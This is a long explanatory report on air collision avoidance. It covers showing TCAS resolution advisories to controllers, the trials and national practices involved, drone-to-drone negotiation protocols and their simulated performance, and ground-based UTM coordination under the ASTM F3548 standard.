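Denmark's accident investigators had also identified the gap in the controller's information. After an incident in Copenhagen in 2001, they recommended considering whether controllers should have access to the advisories that Mode S transponders could already send to the ground, according to *RA Downlink* (2025), a page on the aviation safety reference site SKYbrary.

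### Whom the crew must obey, and when the controller's duty stops

In 2002, a crew that received two opposite commands had no clear rule to rely on. BFU found that ICAO's rules on collision avoidance systems, and the national rules and manuals based on them, were incomplete and partly contradictory. Regulators and equipment manufacturers had interpreted them differently, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

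ICAO's procedures now require a crew to follow a resolution advisory (RA) immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The crew must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the RA. They must report any departure from their clearance as soon as their workload allows, and refuse a contradictory instruction with the words "Unable, TCAS RA". This is the version of the procedures quoted in *TCAS RA Display to Controllers* (2017), a study by Belgocontrol, Belgium's air navigation service.

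Once a pilot reports an RA, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the pilot reports "Clear of conflict". The controller's responsibility for separating the aircraft stops when either of two things happens:

- the aircraft leaves its clearance to comply with an RA; or
- the pilot reports an RA.

This also covers separation from any other aircraft that the manoeuvre directly affects. The controller becomes responsible again when they acknowledge the crew's report that the aircraft is back on its clearance. If the aircraft is still returning to its clearance, the controller can instead issue a new one, and becomes responsible again when the crew acknowledge it.

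The controller's responsibility can therefore end without the controller knowing. Over Überlingen, the Boeing's crew disconnected the autopilot about two seconds after their advisory and began to descend. Under today's wording, the controller's responsibility for separating the Boeing would have ended at about that moment, some 20 seconds before its crew told him anything.

The procedure relies on prompt voice reports, which crews often fail to make. SKYbrary cites studies from 2009 in which controllers heard of half of all RAs within 16 seconds, and pilots reported only 48% of commands to climb or descend. Some reports were wrong or incomplete. Belgocontrol cites an average delay of 29 seconds for controllers of long-distance traffic. At cruising height, where an RA comes about 35 seconds before the closest approach, a report that late would leave the controller about six seconds. The delay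 is understandable, since crews have to fly the manoeuvre first. The remote pilot of an uncrewed aircraft would have to make the same report, but only after receiving the alert over the data link.

### Four ways to send an advisory to the ground

RA downlink sends the advisory to the ground automatically, so the controller doesn't have to wait for the pilot to report it. BFU recommended that ICAO develop it, and EUROCONTROL began a feasibility study in 2003. For EUROCONTROL's *FARADS* (2007), the consultancy Helios Technology compared four technical options. The aim was to deliver 95% of advisories to a control centre within 10 seconds, with at most a 1% chance of showing an advisory that had not occurred.

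The first option uses the Mode S radars that already track aircraft. When TCAS II issues an RA, the transponder stores the details and sets a flag in its ordinary radar replies. When the radar beam next passes, the ground station reads the flag, requests the details and receives them, all within a fraction of a second. Most of the delay comes from waiting for the beam, because a long-range radar may take eight seconds to rotate once. The reply identifies both aircraft. It also includes any restriction the other aircraft has sent, such as "do not pass above", so the ground can receive part of the agreement as well as the resulting command.

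TCAS II also broadcasts its RAs on 1030 MHz when an RA starts, whenever it changes, and otherwise about every eight seconds. A network of simple receivers could pick up these broadcasts without waiting for a radar, but Europe had no such network. The broadcast does not identify the other aircraft, and it identifies the aircraft sending it only by the four-digit code that a controller assigns. Some countries might stop assigning unique codes once they had Mode S everywhere.

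A ground station could instead listen to the coordination messages that the two aircraft exchange, but Helios found this the least practical method. An aircraft often sends these messages from an antenna on top of the fuselage, pointed at the other aircraft, so a receiver below may miss them. The sender's address is also mixed into the error-checking code, and a receiver must already have the address to extract it. Some encounters involve no exchange because only one aircraft has TCAS II. About 80% of aircraft flying under instrument rules in Europe had it at the time, so both aircraft would have it in only 67% of the encounters that produced an RA.

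The fourth possibility was to add the RA to an aircraft's ADS-B transmissions and repeat it every second. International standards did not yet include such a message. Helios estimated that fitting ADS-B Out for this purpose would cost €68,000 per aircraft, or €5,000 if the aircraft needed only new software.

The delays below are the times within which 95% of advisories would arrive. They include four seconds for the ground network and the control centre's computers.

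| Route | Expected delay (seconds) | Worst-case delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Mode S radar, long-distance airspace | 9.1 | 10.9 |
| Mode S radar, near airports | 7.1 | 8.2 |
| ADS-B message | 6 | 8 |
| RA broadcast | 4 | 12 |
| Coordination messages | None calculated; too few would arrive | None calculated |

Helios recommended Mode S where Mode S radars existed and ADS-B elsewhere, provided that aircraft were going to carry ADS-B for other reasons. Some equipment needed correcting first. One manufacturer's units made the resolution advisory (RA) available to the radar only after it had ended, too late to help a controller who was about to give an instruction.

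These delays would have mattered over Überlingen. No downlink could have prevented the controller's first instruction, because he gave it before the advisories existed. With a delay of 9.1 seconds, the advisory telling the Tupolev to climb would have appeared about two seconds after he repeated the instruction, leaving him about 27 seconds before the collision to withdraw it. With a delay of two seconds, which the Czech air navigation service says its system achieves, he could have seen the advisory before he spoke again.

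An advisory can also stay on the controller's screen too long. In a trial at Boston in 1996 and 1997, RAs appeared on controllers' screens 1.3 to 6.1 seconds after they appeared in the cockpit, but stayed there for 18 to 19 seconds after the cockpit display had cleared. A controller who relied on the screen would wait too long before giving the crew new instructions.

### What controllers did in the trials

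EUROCONTROL's first experiment, RADE-1, took place in November 2003 with 30 controllers from ten European centres. Each watched 15 replays based on real incidents, according to *RADE-1 Experimental Report* (Dehn, 2009). Some of the resolution advisories (RAs) resulted from controllers' or pilots' mistakes, others from fast climbs and descents or faulty equipment. Some replays showed no RAs. In others, a label showed either that there was an RA or what it commanded. The strongest version of the alert added a flashing label, a sound and a vibrating cushion on the chair. The RAs appeared either at once or five seconds late.

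The controllers rated the display more favourably than its measured effects justified. After the experiment, 16 rated it as useful, 13 were neutral and one was negative. The average rating was 3.59 out of 5, almost the same as before they had tried it. In memory tests, they knew better with the display which RAs the aircraft had received, but they did not better understand the conflict or how it was likely to develop. Eye-tracking of six controllers found no significant difference in where they looked. Only nine of the 30 noticed that the delay varied, although the median controller wanted a delay of no more than five seconds.

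RADE-1 could not show whether the display prevents contradictory instructions, because the participants only watched and could not speak to the aircraft. In EUROCONTROL's RADE-2 simulations of 2005 and 2006, controllers handled live simulated traffic. SKYbrary reports that RA downlink improved their awareness and made them less likely to give instructions to an aircraft responding to an RA. The controllers showed no sign of concentrating on the RA at the expense of other traffic. This is the best experimental evidence for the display, but EUROCONTROL concluded in 2007 that it had too little data to quantify the safety benefit.

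SESAR, the European programme for modernising air traffic management, tried again at Langen in Germany. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink* (2014) reports that real-time simulations confirmed that the display was feasible but did not establish the best procedure, the safety benefit or the final screen design. The team collected no quantitative results because its simulator could not reproduce authentic resolution advisories. SKYbrary, however, attributes the inconclusive outcome to a lack of real-time simulations.

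The Belgocontrol study was a survey that used questionnaires, interviews and a review of other services' practice. It recommended that Belgium keep its existing display for information only, switch off the accompanying sound and train controllers regularly. The study also examined reports of TCAS events in Belgian airspace. In 2015 it classed 104 of 124 events as unnecessary, meaning that the controller's instructions would have kept the aircraft apart if the crews had followed them. Fast level-offs caused many of these alerts.

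### Would the display help or mislead?

The argument for showing resolution advisories (RAs) to controllers is strongest when a pilot has not reported one. In RADE-1, 29 of the 30 controllers thought the display would help in that situation. A controller who sees a climb command has a reason not to tell that crew to descend, and can warn aircraft above them. With Mode S, 95% of RAs would reach the controller within about nine seconds, whereas a pilot's report takes 29 seconds on average.

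Opponents reply that an RA may have changed by the time the controller sees it. SKYbrary points out that all surveillance information is slightly old, but this is a weak defence of showing a command. An aircraft's position a few seconds ago is still close to its present position, but if an RA had changed from a climb to a descent, the controller would see the opposite of the current command. Such reversals are very rare, however, and a shorter delay would reduce the problem but not remove it.

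A correct and current RA may still mislead the controller if the crew does not follow it. This is partly why the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) opposes displaying RAs to controllers. When a pilot reports an RA by voice, the controller learns that the RA exists, that the crew is following it and that the aircraft is leaving its clearance. IFATCA argues that an automatic message confirms none of these. Over Überlingen, a display would have shown "climb" beside an aircraft that was descending. The controller might have noticed the mismatch from the aircraft's altitude, but he would have had only seconds to judge whether the crew was about to comply.

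False or irrelevant RAs are a further concern. EUROCONTROL specialists told Belgocontrol that they had never found an aircraft sending down the wrong type of RA. Faulty equipment did send empty messages, up to 95% of the total, but software could recognise and remove them. Genuine RAs that require no change to the clearance are harder to deal with. The downlink includes them even though pilots are not required to report them. The UK Civil Aviation Authority feared that controllers would see such an RA and wrongly stop giving instructions. A display could filter them out, but the RADE-1 controllers disagreed about whether it should. Some argued that a startled pilot might overreact even to an unnecessary RA.

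*ACAS RA Downlink Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hilburn, 2007) worked through five kinds of encounter with one controller, each with and without a display of resolution advisories (RAs). The analysis suggested that the display would help a controller find the aircraft faster. It also suggested that a controller who had seen an RA might mishear the pilot's report as what the screen had led them to expect, or ask the crew about the RA just as the crew was trying to report it. The controller might also provisionally hand over responsibility for the aircraft on seeing an RA, although the rules required a report or a manoeuvre first. If neither followed, the controller and the crew could each believe that the other was in charge. One controller's account cannot show how often this would happen, but the risk would remain even if the display worked perfectly.

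### What the controller must do on seeing an RA

Most services that display RAs avoid changing the law by treating them as information only. Belgocontrol's lawyers concluded that an RA on the screen does not reduce the controller's responsibility. Until the aircraft departs from its clearance in order to follow the RA, or its pilot reports the RA, the controller must keep giving instructions to prevent a collision, even if the crew does not answer.

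This is legally clear but hard to follow in practice. A controller who sees that two aircraft have 30 seconds to avoid each other has a duty to act but also a good reason not to interfere. Czech controllers train not to contradict a displayed RA, although they remain responsible until the pilot reports it. Under Hungarian rules, controllers must disregard the display when they issue a clearance, but they usually wait for the pilot to confirm.

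Lawyers at EUROCONTROL and DFS, the German air navigation service, proposed a clearer rule. A controller told of an RA by any means, including downlink, would stop being responsible for separating that aircraft and would not try to change its path until told that the conflict was over. They also wanted controllers to give up this responsibility only for aircraft that had received RAs. The present wording could also cover other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre that have not yet received an RA, and these would lose the controller's protection before getting any from TCAS.

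Belgocontrol rejected the proposal because not every control centre has the display, so a crew would not know whether a controller had seen their RA and stopped separating them from other traffic. A crew whose RA required no change of path and no report might also reasonably expect the controller's service to continue. The objection is serious, because pilots receive no indication that the ground has received the RA. A rule that transfers responsibility by data link would need to include a way of notifying the crew of the transfer.

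Neither approach settles who would be liable after an accident. Belgocontrol's lawyers considered the risk to a controller who uses the displayed RA and the risk to a service that has the information but does not show it. They concluded that a court would have to decide each case on its facts.

### Who displays advisories

Air navigation services have reached different conclusions from much the same evidence. The table shows the position Belgocontrol described in 2017, except where another year is listed.

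| Country or centre | Practice |
|---|---|
| Czech Republic | Shows the RA and its direction in red above the call sign, for information only |
| Hungary | Shows the RA in the aircraft's label, for information only |
| Belgium | Shows the RA, for information only |
| Luxembourg | Introduced the display in 2009 |
| Germany | Was considering it |
| EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre | Had no plan to use it |
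| France and the United States | Had decided against it |
| United Kingdom | Regulator prohibited the display (policy of 2013) |
| Tokyo, Belfast and Cardiff | Had installed it but switched it off by 2012 |

According to papers for a 2012 ICAO conference, one reason for switching the displays off was that they added another alert to screens that already had many. SKYbrary's page, last modified in March 2025, states that some services display RAs but does not name those services, so individual entries in the table may have changed. In 2017 ICAO's procedures acknowledged that a service might display RAs but did not specify how controllers should use them. On a flight from Prague to London that year, a Czech controller could have seen the crew's RA within two seconds, while a British controller would have had to wait for the pilot to report it.

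## How would autonomous aircraft negotiate who gives way before a collision threatens?

A resolution advisory comes at most 35 seconds before two aircraft are closest, which leaves no time to discuss alternatives. Autonomous aircraft could settle the conflict earlier, during tactical separation, by agreeing which of them will slow down, wait or land second. Controllers make these decisions for airliners but not for small drones, and the services that coordinate drone routes before take-off may react too slowly when wind delays one drone or another stays too long on a landing pad.

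Engineers have proposed several kinds of V2V message to fill this gap. *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (Sabet, 2026), a preprint from May, describes one system in detail and tests it with radios on six drones and a large simulation. Sabet starts from the premise that UTM planners have specified strategic deconfliction closely but have left open which messages aircraft should exchange for tactical separation.

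### Why a position is not enough

Suppose a delivery drone is flying at 15 metres a second and is about to stop above a customer's garden. A nearby drone using only position and velocity would predict that the delivery drone will be almost 150 metres past the garden in ten seconds. If the delivery drone also sent its intent to stop, the nearby drone could plan a path around the garden.

Namuduri, Mandapaka and Kidane argue in *The Philosophy of UAS-to-UAS Communications* that ADS-B and Remote ID cannot prevent collisions between drones because neither provides enough information about intent. Remote ID, which the FAA requires, broadcasts a drone's identity and location. Sabet adds that neither broadcast lets an aircraft indicate how long its information remains valid or whether it has agreed to give way.

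NASA researchers had already simulated how well drones could avoid each other without sharing intent. In *Vehicle to Vehicle (V2V) communication for Collision avoidance for Multi-copters*, Chakrabarty, Ippolito and colleagues modelled delivery flights over downtown Indianapolis. Each drone sent its identity, position and velocity, the time, the distance it needed others to keep, and whether it was on an emergency flight. The receiving drone's software used this velocity to estimate where the sender was now and where it would be at the end of the receiver's next planning step. It then drew a zone around the two positions and planned a path outside it.

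In one run, two drones flew the same route from opposite ends, and the one that was replanning kept the required distance from the other. In a second run, the oncoming drone declared an emergency and asked for 50 metres of clearance. The replanning drone turned back and hovered near its take-off point, over a park the researchers had set aside for such cases.

Neither run needed negotiation, because one drone kept to its route while the other planned around it. If both had replanned from the same data, they might have dodged to the same side. TCAS II uses restriction messages to keep two aircraft from both climbing or both descending, but the NASA drones had no such messages. The planner also assumed that the other drone's reported position and velocity were exact when sent, and the researchers left the effects of lost messages for later work.

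They did find that messages arrived late enough to matter. If two drones fly towards each other at 30 metres a second each, they close at 60 metres a second. A delay of 250 milliseconds then costs 15 metres:

60 metres a second × 0.25 seconds = 15 metres

In the NASA simulation, each drone sent its position once a second, so two drones could get 60 metres closer between messages.

The receiver can correct for most of this distance by moving the old position forward, as the NASA software did, but it can't correct for a change of speed or direction made after the message was sent. If a drone brakes at 5 metres a second squared just after sending, the receiver's estimate is wrong by 16 centimetres after 250 milliseconds, but 22.5 metres after three seconds without another message. One late message therefore does less harm than several missing in a row, and an unannounced stop, as in the garden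 example, can do more harm than either.

### Deciding who has priority

Two aircraft that know each other's intent still need a way to decide which of them changes its plan. Pilots follow existing rules of the air. For example, when two crewed aircraft meet head-on, both turn right. Namuduri and colleagues consider such rules insufficient for autonomous aircraft because the rules rely on a person to make the decision. They propose that every drone broadcast a priority, so that when two drones come too close, the one with the lower priority yields.

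A working group at the engineering association IEEE has built on this idea in preparing P1920.2, a proposed standard for V2V communication between uncrewed aircraft. In *V2V UAS Communications and Use Cases for Advanced Air Mobility*, Namuduri, Gür and colleagues describe the situations the group wants the standard to cover, assuming medium to large aircraft that can carry a passenger, such as air taxis. In the simplest case, two aircraft are due to reach a crossing at almost the same time. The one with the higher priority requests the right of way, and the other slows down to cross after it.

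Merging is more complicated because an aircraft joining a line of traffic needs a gap that may not exist. It sends a request to the nearest aircraft that is still far enough from the junction to adjust. That aircraft confirms, slows down and reports when the gap is open. If the yielding aircraft misses its deadline, it can set a new one, and the joining aircraft tries to stay nearby until then.

This exchange resembles what a controller does when sequencing arrivals, but it assumes an infinitely long entrance ramp, so the joining aircraft never runs out of room. A real air taxi would eventually reach the end of the ramp or run low on battery, and would then need an immediate answer. The published exchange for the crossing also leaves out how the aircraft compare priorities and what they do after an error. Two aircraft with equal priority could both expect to go first, unless they had a tie-breaker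 like the address rule in TCAS II.

Two delivery companies would each want their own drone to have priority, so someone other than the operators would have to assign it. Giving priority to an ambulance flight is an easy decision, but choosing between two parcel deliveries is harder, and a fixed ranking could make one company's drones wait every time.

The working group's aircraft would regularly broadcast a "heartbeat" containing their position, speed, priority and intent. The intent field holds a single whole number, which can represent a code such as "merging" but cannot describe a path. Other drones would therefore receive notice of a manoeuvre but not the exact path it will follow.

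### A proposal, a commitment and an expiry time

Sabet's protocol uses two kinds of message. The first is a beacon, which every drone broadcasts ten times a second. It contains the drone's position and velocity, what it intends to do over the next few seconds, how reliable its navigation is, how well it can detect other traffic and how much freedom it has to manoeuvre. Other drones must not treat the stated intent as a promise, since it is only a current plan, and they must not rely on the information after it expires.

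Drones send the second kind only when they need an agreement. Each such message marks one of four stages:

- PROPOSE asks for a specific action, such as letting the sender land first.
- COMMIT confirms that the sender will carry out an action within a stated time.
- ABORT cancels the arrangement because circumstances have changed.
- CLEAR marks its completion.

The message also includes a purpose, such as yielding, joining a landing sequence, freeing a pad or rejoining the traffic after an abandoned landing. Every drone in range receives the broadcast, so a third drone can account for an agreement between two others.

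Suppose drones A and B are delivering to the same pad. A is eight seconds away and needs six seconds over the pad to lower its parcel. B is ten seconds away, so it would arrive while A is still there. The timings below are invented, but the messages follow the protocol.

| Seconds | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Predicts from B's beacon that both will need the pad at once | Makes the same prediction from A's beacon |
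| 0.5 | Sends PROPOSE: A first, B second | |
| 0.8 | | Sends COMMIT: B will stay clear of the pad for 15 seconds; starts to slow down |
| 1 | Receives the COMMIT and continues | |
| 8 | Reaches the pad | Waits at a distance |
| 14 | Leaves the pad and sends CLEAR | Receives the CLEAR and resumes its approach |
| 17 | | Reaches the pad |

B's commitment to wait expires at 15.8 seconds. If A's parcel has jammed and A is still over the pad, B stays away anyway because A's beacons show that the pad is occupied, and A can send a new PROPOSE. If both drones had proposed to land first, they would have needed a further rule, such as priority, to choose between the proposals.

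Suppose that A never receives the COMMIT. B has slowed down as agreed, but A has no confirmation of the agreement and cannot rely on it. Under the protocol, A's software falls back on B's beacons. These show that B is slowing and is set to wait, so A may be able to continue with a wider safety margin. If the beacons are missing too, the software treats B's position as increasingly uncertain, and A may have to slow down as well. Both drones might then wait for a few seconds while the pad is empty. If they still come too close, the last-resort collision avoidance system acts.

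Another acknowledgement would not solve the problem. A could confirm that it had received the COMMIT, but B would then depend on that confirmation, which could also be lost. However many replies the drones exchange, the sender of the last one cannot confirm that it arrived. The protocol cannot remove this uncertainty, but its expiry times limit how long it can last.

A lost ABORT is more dangerous than a lost COMMIT. Suppose B's battery fails five seconds into the example and B has to land at once. If A misses the ABORT, then under the last agreement A received, B waits for almost 11 more seconds. B's beacons would reveal the change if they arrived, but the fault that blocked the ABORT may block them too. Sabet's software reduces the danger by relying less on commitments as its information gets worse. Shorter commitments would also help, but drones would have to renew them more often, adding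 messages to a crowded channel.

### Six radios and a simulated city

Sabet fitted six mid-sized drones with radios that communicate directly with each other, without a ground relay. The radios used C-V2X, a technology developed for cars, and transmitted in a band meant for road vehicles. She chose the band for the experiment and does not claim it would suit aviation permanently.

Besides flying the six drones, Sabet tested the hardware and software on the ground, added simulated traffic to real flights, and then simulated much denser traffic than anyone could fly. In all, the study covers 141,944 runs totaling 9,644 hours, or about four minutes a run.

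The flights could show that the radios worked in the air, but the effects of a crowded channel had to be simulated. Drones spread evenly at one height would be about 140 metres apart at 50 aircraft per square kilometre and about 63 metres apart at 250. The radios had an effective range of roughly 700 to 1,300 metres. Within one kilometre, a drone would have about 157 others around it at the lower density and 785 at the higher one. At ten beacons a second each, those drones would send about 1,570 or 7,850 messages a second, compared with 60 from six drones.

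The study compares three arrangements:

- **Strategic-only.** Drones share their routes through UTM before take-off and seek a new approval in flight when a conflict arises.
- **Tactical without V2V.** Onboard software predicts conflicts and resolves them, but the drones do not exchange V2V messages.
- **Tactical with V2V.** The same family of software also uses the beacons and the negotiated agreements.

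All three have the same last-resort collision avoidance, and none includes an air traffic controller.

The results come from a preprint by a single author, Sabet, a doctoral candidate at Cornell University. Qualcomm supplied the prototype radios. Some simulations use maps of New York and Los Angeles and a formula for how buildings weaken or delay signals, but Sabet measured the radios in open fields, not in those cities' streets. Most tests use one class of drone, whereas a real city would have small quadcopters and air taxis that brake and turn very differently. The paper gives statistical margins for many results, but these describe variation between runs, not how closely the model resembles a city.

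### How reception changed with density

The simulated drones missed many more messages as traffic grew denser. The severely impaired link in the last column represents a radio network that has long delays and loses 6% of messages even without crowding.

| Aircraft per square kilometre | Messages received | Delay within which 95% of received messages arrived, normal link | Messages over 250 milliseconds late, severely impaired link |
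|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 82–85% | 89 milliseconds | 76% |
| 150 | 55–60% | 130 milliseconds | 91% |
| 250 | 31% | 131 milliseconds | 91% |

The delay on a normal link hardly changes between 150 and 250 aircraft, although reception falls by almost half. Delay is measured only for messages that arrive, so it can stay low even when most are lost. A V2V specification based on delay alone would therefore miss the system's main weakness in dense traffic.

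Sabet's settings largely explain the poor results in the last column. The severely impaired link has a built-in delay of 250 milliseconds, equal to the deadline, so most messages were bound to be late. On a moderately impaired link, with a built-in delay of 120 milliseconds, only about half a percent of messages missed the deadline, even with 250 aircraft. The results give little information about delays between those two values, where a working system might have to operate.

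Message loss affects an agreement more than a beacon, because an agreement needs at least two messages to arrive. If each message had an 82% chance of arriving and the drones sent it only once, a PROPOSE and its COMMIT would both arrive 67% of the time. If each message had a 55% chance, both would arrive 30% of the time, and with a 31% chance, about 10%. Repeating messages would improve the odds but also fill the channel further. At 150 aircraft per square kilometre, the drones would have to fall back on beacons for most of their decisions unless they repeated messages or gave agreements priority over routine messages.

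### What the drones gained and lost

V2V clearly improved results in some tests and worsened them in others. The table gives results from three of the tests. In the busy-pad test, drones stayed too long on the pad or had to abandon their landings. In the poor-sensor test, drones could detect their neighbours only intermittently. In the impaired-link test, the radio network got worse.

| Measure | Aircraft per square kilometre | Compared with | Without V2V | With V2V |
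|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest queue at a busy pad | 50 | Strategic-only | 17 | 4 |
| Abandoned landings at a busy pad | 50 | Strategic-only | 29 | 3 |
| Closest distance near a busy pad | 50 | Strategic-only | 0.65 metres | 12.9 metres |
| Tracks lost with poor sensors | 150 | Tactical without V2V | 14,636 | 201 |
| Conflicts with poor sensors | 150 | Tactical without V2V | 21.3 | 1.0 |
| Flights completed per hour, normal link | 150 | Strategic-only | 1,152 | 853 |
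| Flights completed per hour, severely impaired link | 150 | Strategic-only | 840 | 507 |

The fall in lost tracks is the largest improvement. A track is the running estimate of another aircraft's position, and a drone can lose it when its own sensors can no longer follow that aircraft. Beacons and reports from neighbouring aircraft kept the estimate updated. This benefit does not depend on negotiation, so simpler vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) systems might provide much of it.

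The busy-pad results are better evidence for negotiation, because the drones had to agree on an order. But the baseline was strategic-only coordination, which has no software for resolving such conflicts in flight, so part of the improvement may come from having that software rather than from the messages.

V2V also helped at 50 aircraft per square kilometre when an obstacle or a new restriction appeared during the flight. With strategic coordination alone, drones completed 1,060 to 1,290 flights an hour and had to hold 28 to 79 times. With V2V, they completed 1,960 to 2,660 flights an hour and did not have to hold. Across the densities in this test, drones with V2V received the new information about 3.4 seconds earlier on average. A drone flying at 30 metres a second covers about 100 metres in that time.

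At 150 aircraft, V2V completed 26% fewer flights than strategic-only coordination on a normal link and 40% fewer on a severely impaired one. Sabet attributes the lower output to caution, since the software rejects doubtful messages and allows more room when information is old. That is a fair account of part of the result, but V2V also eliminated the holds that averaged more than two minutes under strategic-only coordination.

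Collision avoidance, the last resort, activated 682 times on the normal link and 717 times on the severely impaired one. The longest 5% of these interventions lasted at least 45 to 50 seconds. If collision avoidance is needed this often, the negotiation has not reliably kept the drones apart.

The limit is clearest at busy pads, where the closest distance between drones fell to between 0.45 and 0.71 metres with V2V and 150 aircraft per square kilometre. If that distance is measured between their centres, mid-sized drones may already be touching. Deadlocks, in which drones wait for each other and none proceeds, also became much more common. Sabet concludes that dense hotspots need stronger rules about how many drones may approach and in what order. A ground computer with data on the whole queue may be better placed to apply these rules than the drones themselves.

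In her account, the system works best at about 50 aircraft per square kilometre, becomes unpredictable between 100 and 150, and breaks down at 250. These figures apply to her radios, software and scenarios, and she does not present any of them as a safe operating limit. The favourable results at 50 would justify flight tests with more aircraft, and the results at 150 are a strong reason not to rely on negotiation alone around a crowded pad.

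### Checking who sent a message

A false message can do more damage than a missing one, because a drone that accepts a forged COMMIT may fly into space that another aircraft has not given up. If no COMMIT arrives, the drone can still act cautiously. The NASA message had a checksum, which detects accidental damage to the data, but no field that proved who had sent it. Any transmitter could have set the emergency flag and made other drones turn back.

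Sabet's drones authenticate each message before their software uses it. They also check its sequence and age to detect genuine messages that someone has recorded and replayed. She tested the system with these checks on and off while sending it forged, replayed and otherwise faulty messages.

| Fault | Aircraft per square kilometre | Bad messages rejected with checks on | Bad messages accepted with checks on | Bad messages accepted with checks off |
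|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged messages | 50 | 166,744 | 0 | 163,874 |
| Replayed messages | 50 | 161,082 | 0 | 159,170 |
| Mixed faults | 150 | 5,168,205 | 0 | 5,349,010 |

The result strongly supports authentication, since the unprotected system accepted a very large number of bad messages. However, the test covered only faults that the checks were designed to catch. An attacker with a stolen key, or a faulty drone with a valid one, could still send messages that pass every check, because authentication establishes who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not whether the position in it is correct.

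A separate test examined that problem by corrupting the drones' satellite navigation. At 200 aircraft per square kilometre, strategic-only coordination produced 16,096 false clearances, in which the software wrongly treated a conflict as resolved. Tactical software without V2V produced 44,551, because it acted quickly on bad positions. Adding V2V to tactical software reduced false clearances by an average of about 8,500 across the densities tested, mainly because the software responded more cautiously to doubtful data. In the densest traffic, this caution badly degraded the system. More generally, tactical software's faster reactions can multiply errors as well as correct conflicts.

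### Adding a helicopter

Many aircraft near a city will not take part in any drone negotiation. Sabet simulated uncooperative intruders flying through traffic of 50 aircraft per square kilometre. There were 42 conflicts with intruders under strategic coordination alone, six with tactical software but no vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) messages, and none with both tactical software and V2V. The messages kept the participating drones from creating new conflicts with each other as they moved out of the intruder's way, although they could not reveal what the intruder would do next.

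The Israeli company Ciconia instead wants to include crewed aircraft in the exchange. On 12 August 2026, the San Bernardino County Fire Protection District in California hosted a demonstration of its Coordination & Collision Avoidance System. Firefighters have a use for the system because drones and helicopters may need to work over the same fire. AIN's *Ciconia Demonstrates Lightweight Coordination & Collision Avoidance System* (2026) reports that one drone and two Robinson R44 helicopters flew close together carrying the system. It guided a helicopter pilot away from the drone, and can steer the drone away if the helicopter comes too close. The aircraft communicate directly, without a satellite or mobile phone network.

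*Preventing Drone and Helicopter Collisions in Dense, Low-Altitude Operations* (McNabb, 2025) describes a three-stage system. It first warns the helicopter pilot and the drone operator, then recommends a manoeuvre, and if necessary takes control of the drone until the danger has passed. The helicopter pilot can refuse a recommendation, so the system can make the drone give way.

Helicopters often work close together, so a system that warned of every nearby aircraft would sound constantly, and pilots would learn to ignore it. Ciconia claims almost no false alarms, but McNabb gives no figures to support this. She reports that in earlier tests pilots were reluctant to fly fast towards the drone because they were unsure it would move in time. They flew more confidently as they gained experience with the system. Pilots in a real operation would need some of that experience before relying on it,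 and a helicopter crew arriving from another county might have none.

A demonstration with three aircraft can show that the equipment works in a prepared encounter. It does not test the crowded channels and competing claims to a pad that caused the worst results in Sabet's simulations, and it leaves out the controller. The technology shares flight paths and gives instructions without relying on centralised air traffic control, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli tech company works to prevent drone, helicopter collisions*. This is useful at a remote wildfire, where controllers may have no coverage. Near an airport, however, a controller could be guiding the same helicopter and would first learn of the new manoeuvre from the pilot's report or from the turn on the screen.

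## What changes when aircraft coordinate through computers on the ground?

In UTM, the operators' computers, rather than the drones, negotiate by exchanging planned routes over the internet. They can agree minutes before a conflict which drone will give way, when one of the drones can simply wait on the ground.

Each operator uses a software service that plans its flights and exchanges data with other operators' services, so no central computer holds every plan. An operator can build its own service or hire one. When the delivery companies Wing and Manna began flying in the same part of Dallas in 2024, Wing used its own service and Manna used one from ANRA Technologies, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA “authorises UTM-based multi-operator BVLOS flights in Dallas ahead of schedule”*. Under proposed Part 146, the FAA would certify the companies that provide these services as automated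 data service providers.

The services need a common format and common procedures. The standards body ASTM International defines both in F3548, which the US network uses.

### One flight under the standard

The operator's service first turns the route into a chain of overlapping volumes, which are blocks of airspace with a start and end time. ASTM's *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021) calls this chain an operational intent. The width of each volume depends on how accurately the drone navigates and holds its path, and the times allow for wind and a late departure. Only the service that creates the volumes needs data on the drone's performance, because other services only check whether the volumes overlap with their own.

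The service then searches a shared index, called the discovery and synchronisation service, for nearby plans. The index holds only each plan's approximate location and the contact details of the service that manages it. Because the locations are approximate, the search returns every plan that overlaps and some that are only close. The planning service then requests the exact volumes from the other services and compares them with its own. Two plans conflict if any of their volumes share a point in space and their times overlap.

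Another company could change its plan during this comparison, so the index gives every version of a plan a unique number. A service filing a new plan must include the current numbers of all nearby plans. If one is missing or out of date, the index rejects the new plan. InterUSS, an open-source project for UTM software, ran tests for the US network in which the index correctly rejected an overlapping plan that lacked the other plan's number. The index checks that a service had the latest plans, but not that it compared them correctly.

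The plan's status is "accepted" once the index has it. The status changes to "activated" when the operator is ready to fly and to "ended" when the drone no longer needs the airspace.

The standard specifies how to detect a conflict but lets each company decide how to resolve it. Before take-off, an operator can change the route, height or time, and if none of these works, the flight cannot go ahead. In the air, a drone with no free route needs tactical avoidance or some form of arbitration, and the standard covers neither.

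Regulators decide which flights have priority. If the regulator does not allow flights of equal priority to overlap, the one planned first keeps its place. The ASTM standard has no fairness requirements, so a company that files early could repeatedly take the best times. It does require services to log data that could inform later rules on fair access.

### Two companies and one park

Suppose companies A and B both plan to fly a drone over a park at the same height. Each drone needs 20 seconds to cross, and each company allows for its drone being up to 20 seconds early or late, so each reserves the airspace for a minute. A expects to cross from 12:04:20 to 12:04:40, and B from 12:04:50 to 12:05:10. This example uses invented times but follows the steps in the standard.

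| Time | Company A's service | Company B's service |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | Queries the index and finds no plans over the park | |
| 12:00:01 | | Queries the index and finds none either |
| 12:00:02 | Files a plan for 12:04:00–12:05:00; the index accepts it | |
| 12:00:03 | | Files a plan for 12:04:30–12:05:30; the index refuses it because A's version number is missing |
| 12:00:04 | Sends its exact volumes to B's service | Finds a 30-second overlap |
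| 12:00:05 | | Delays take-off by 40 seconds and files again with A's number; the index accepts the plan |

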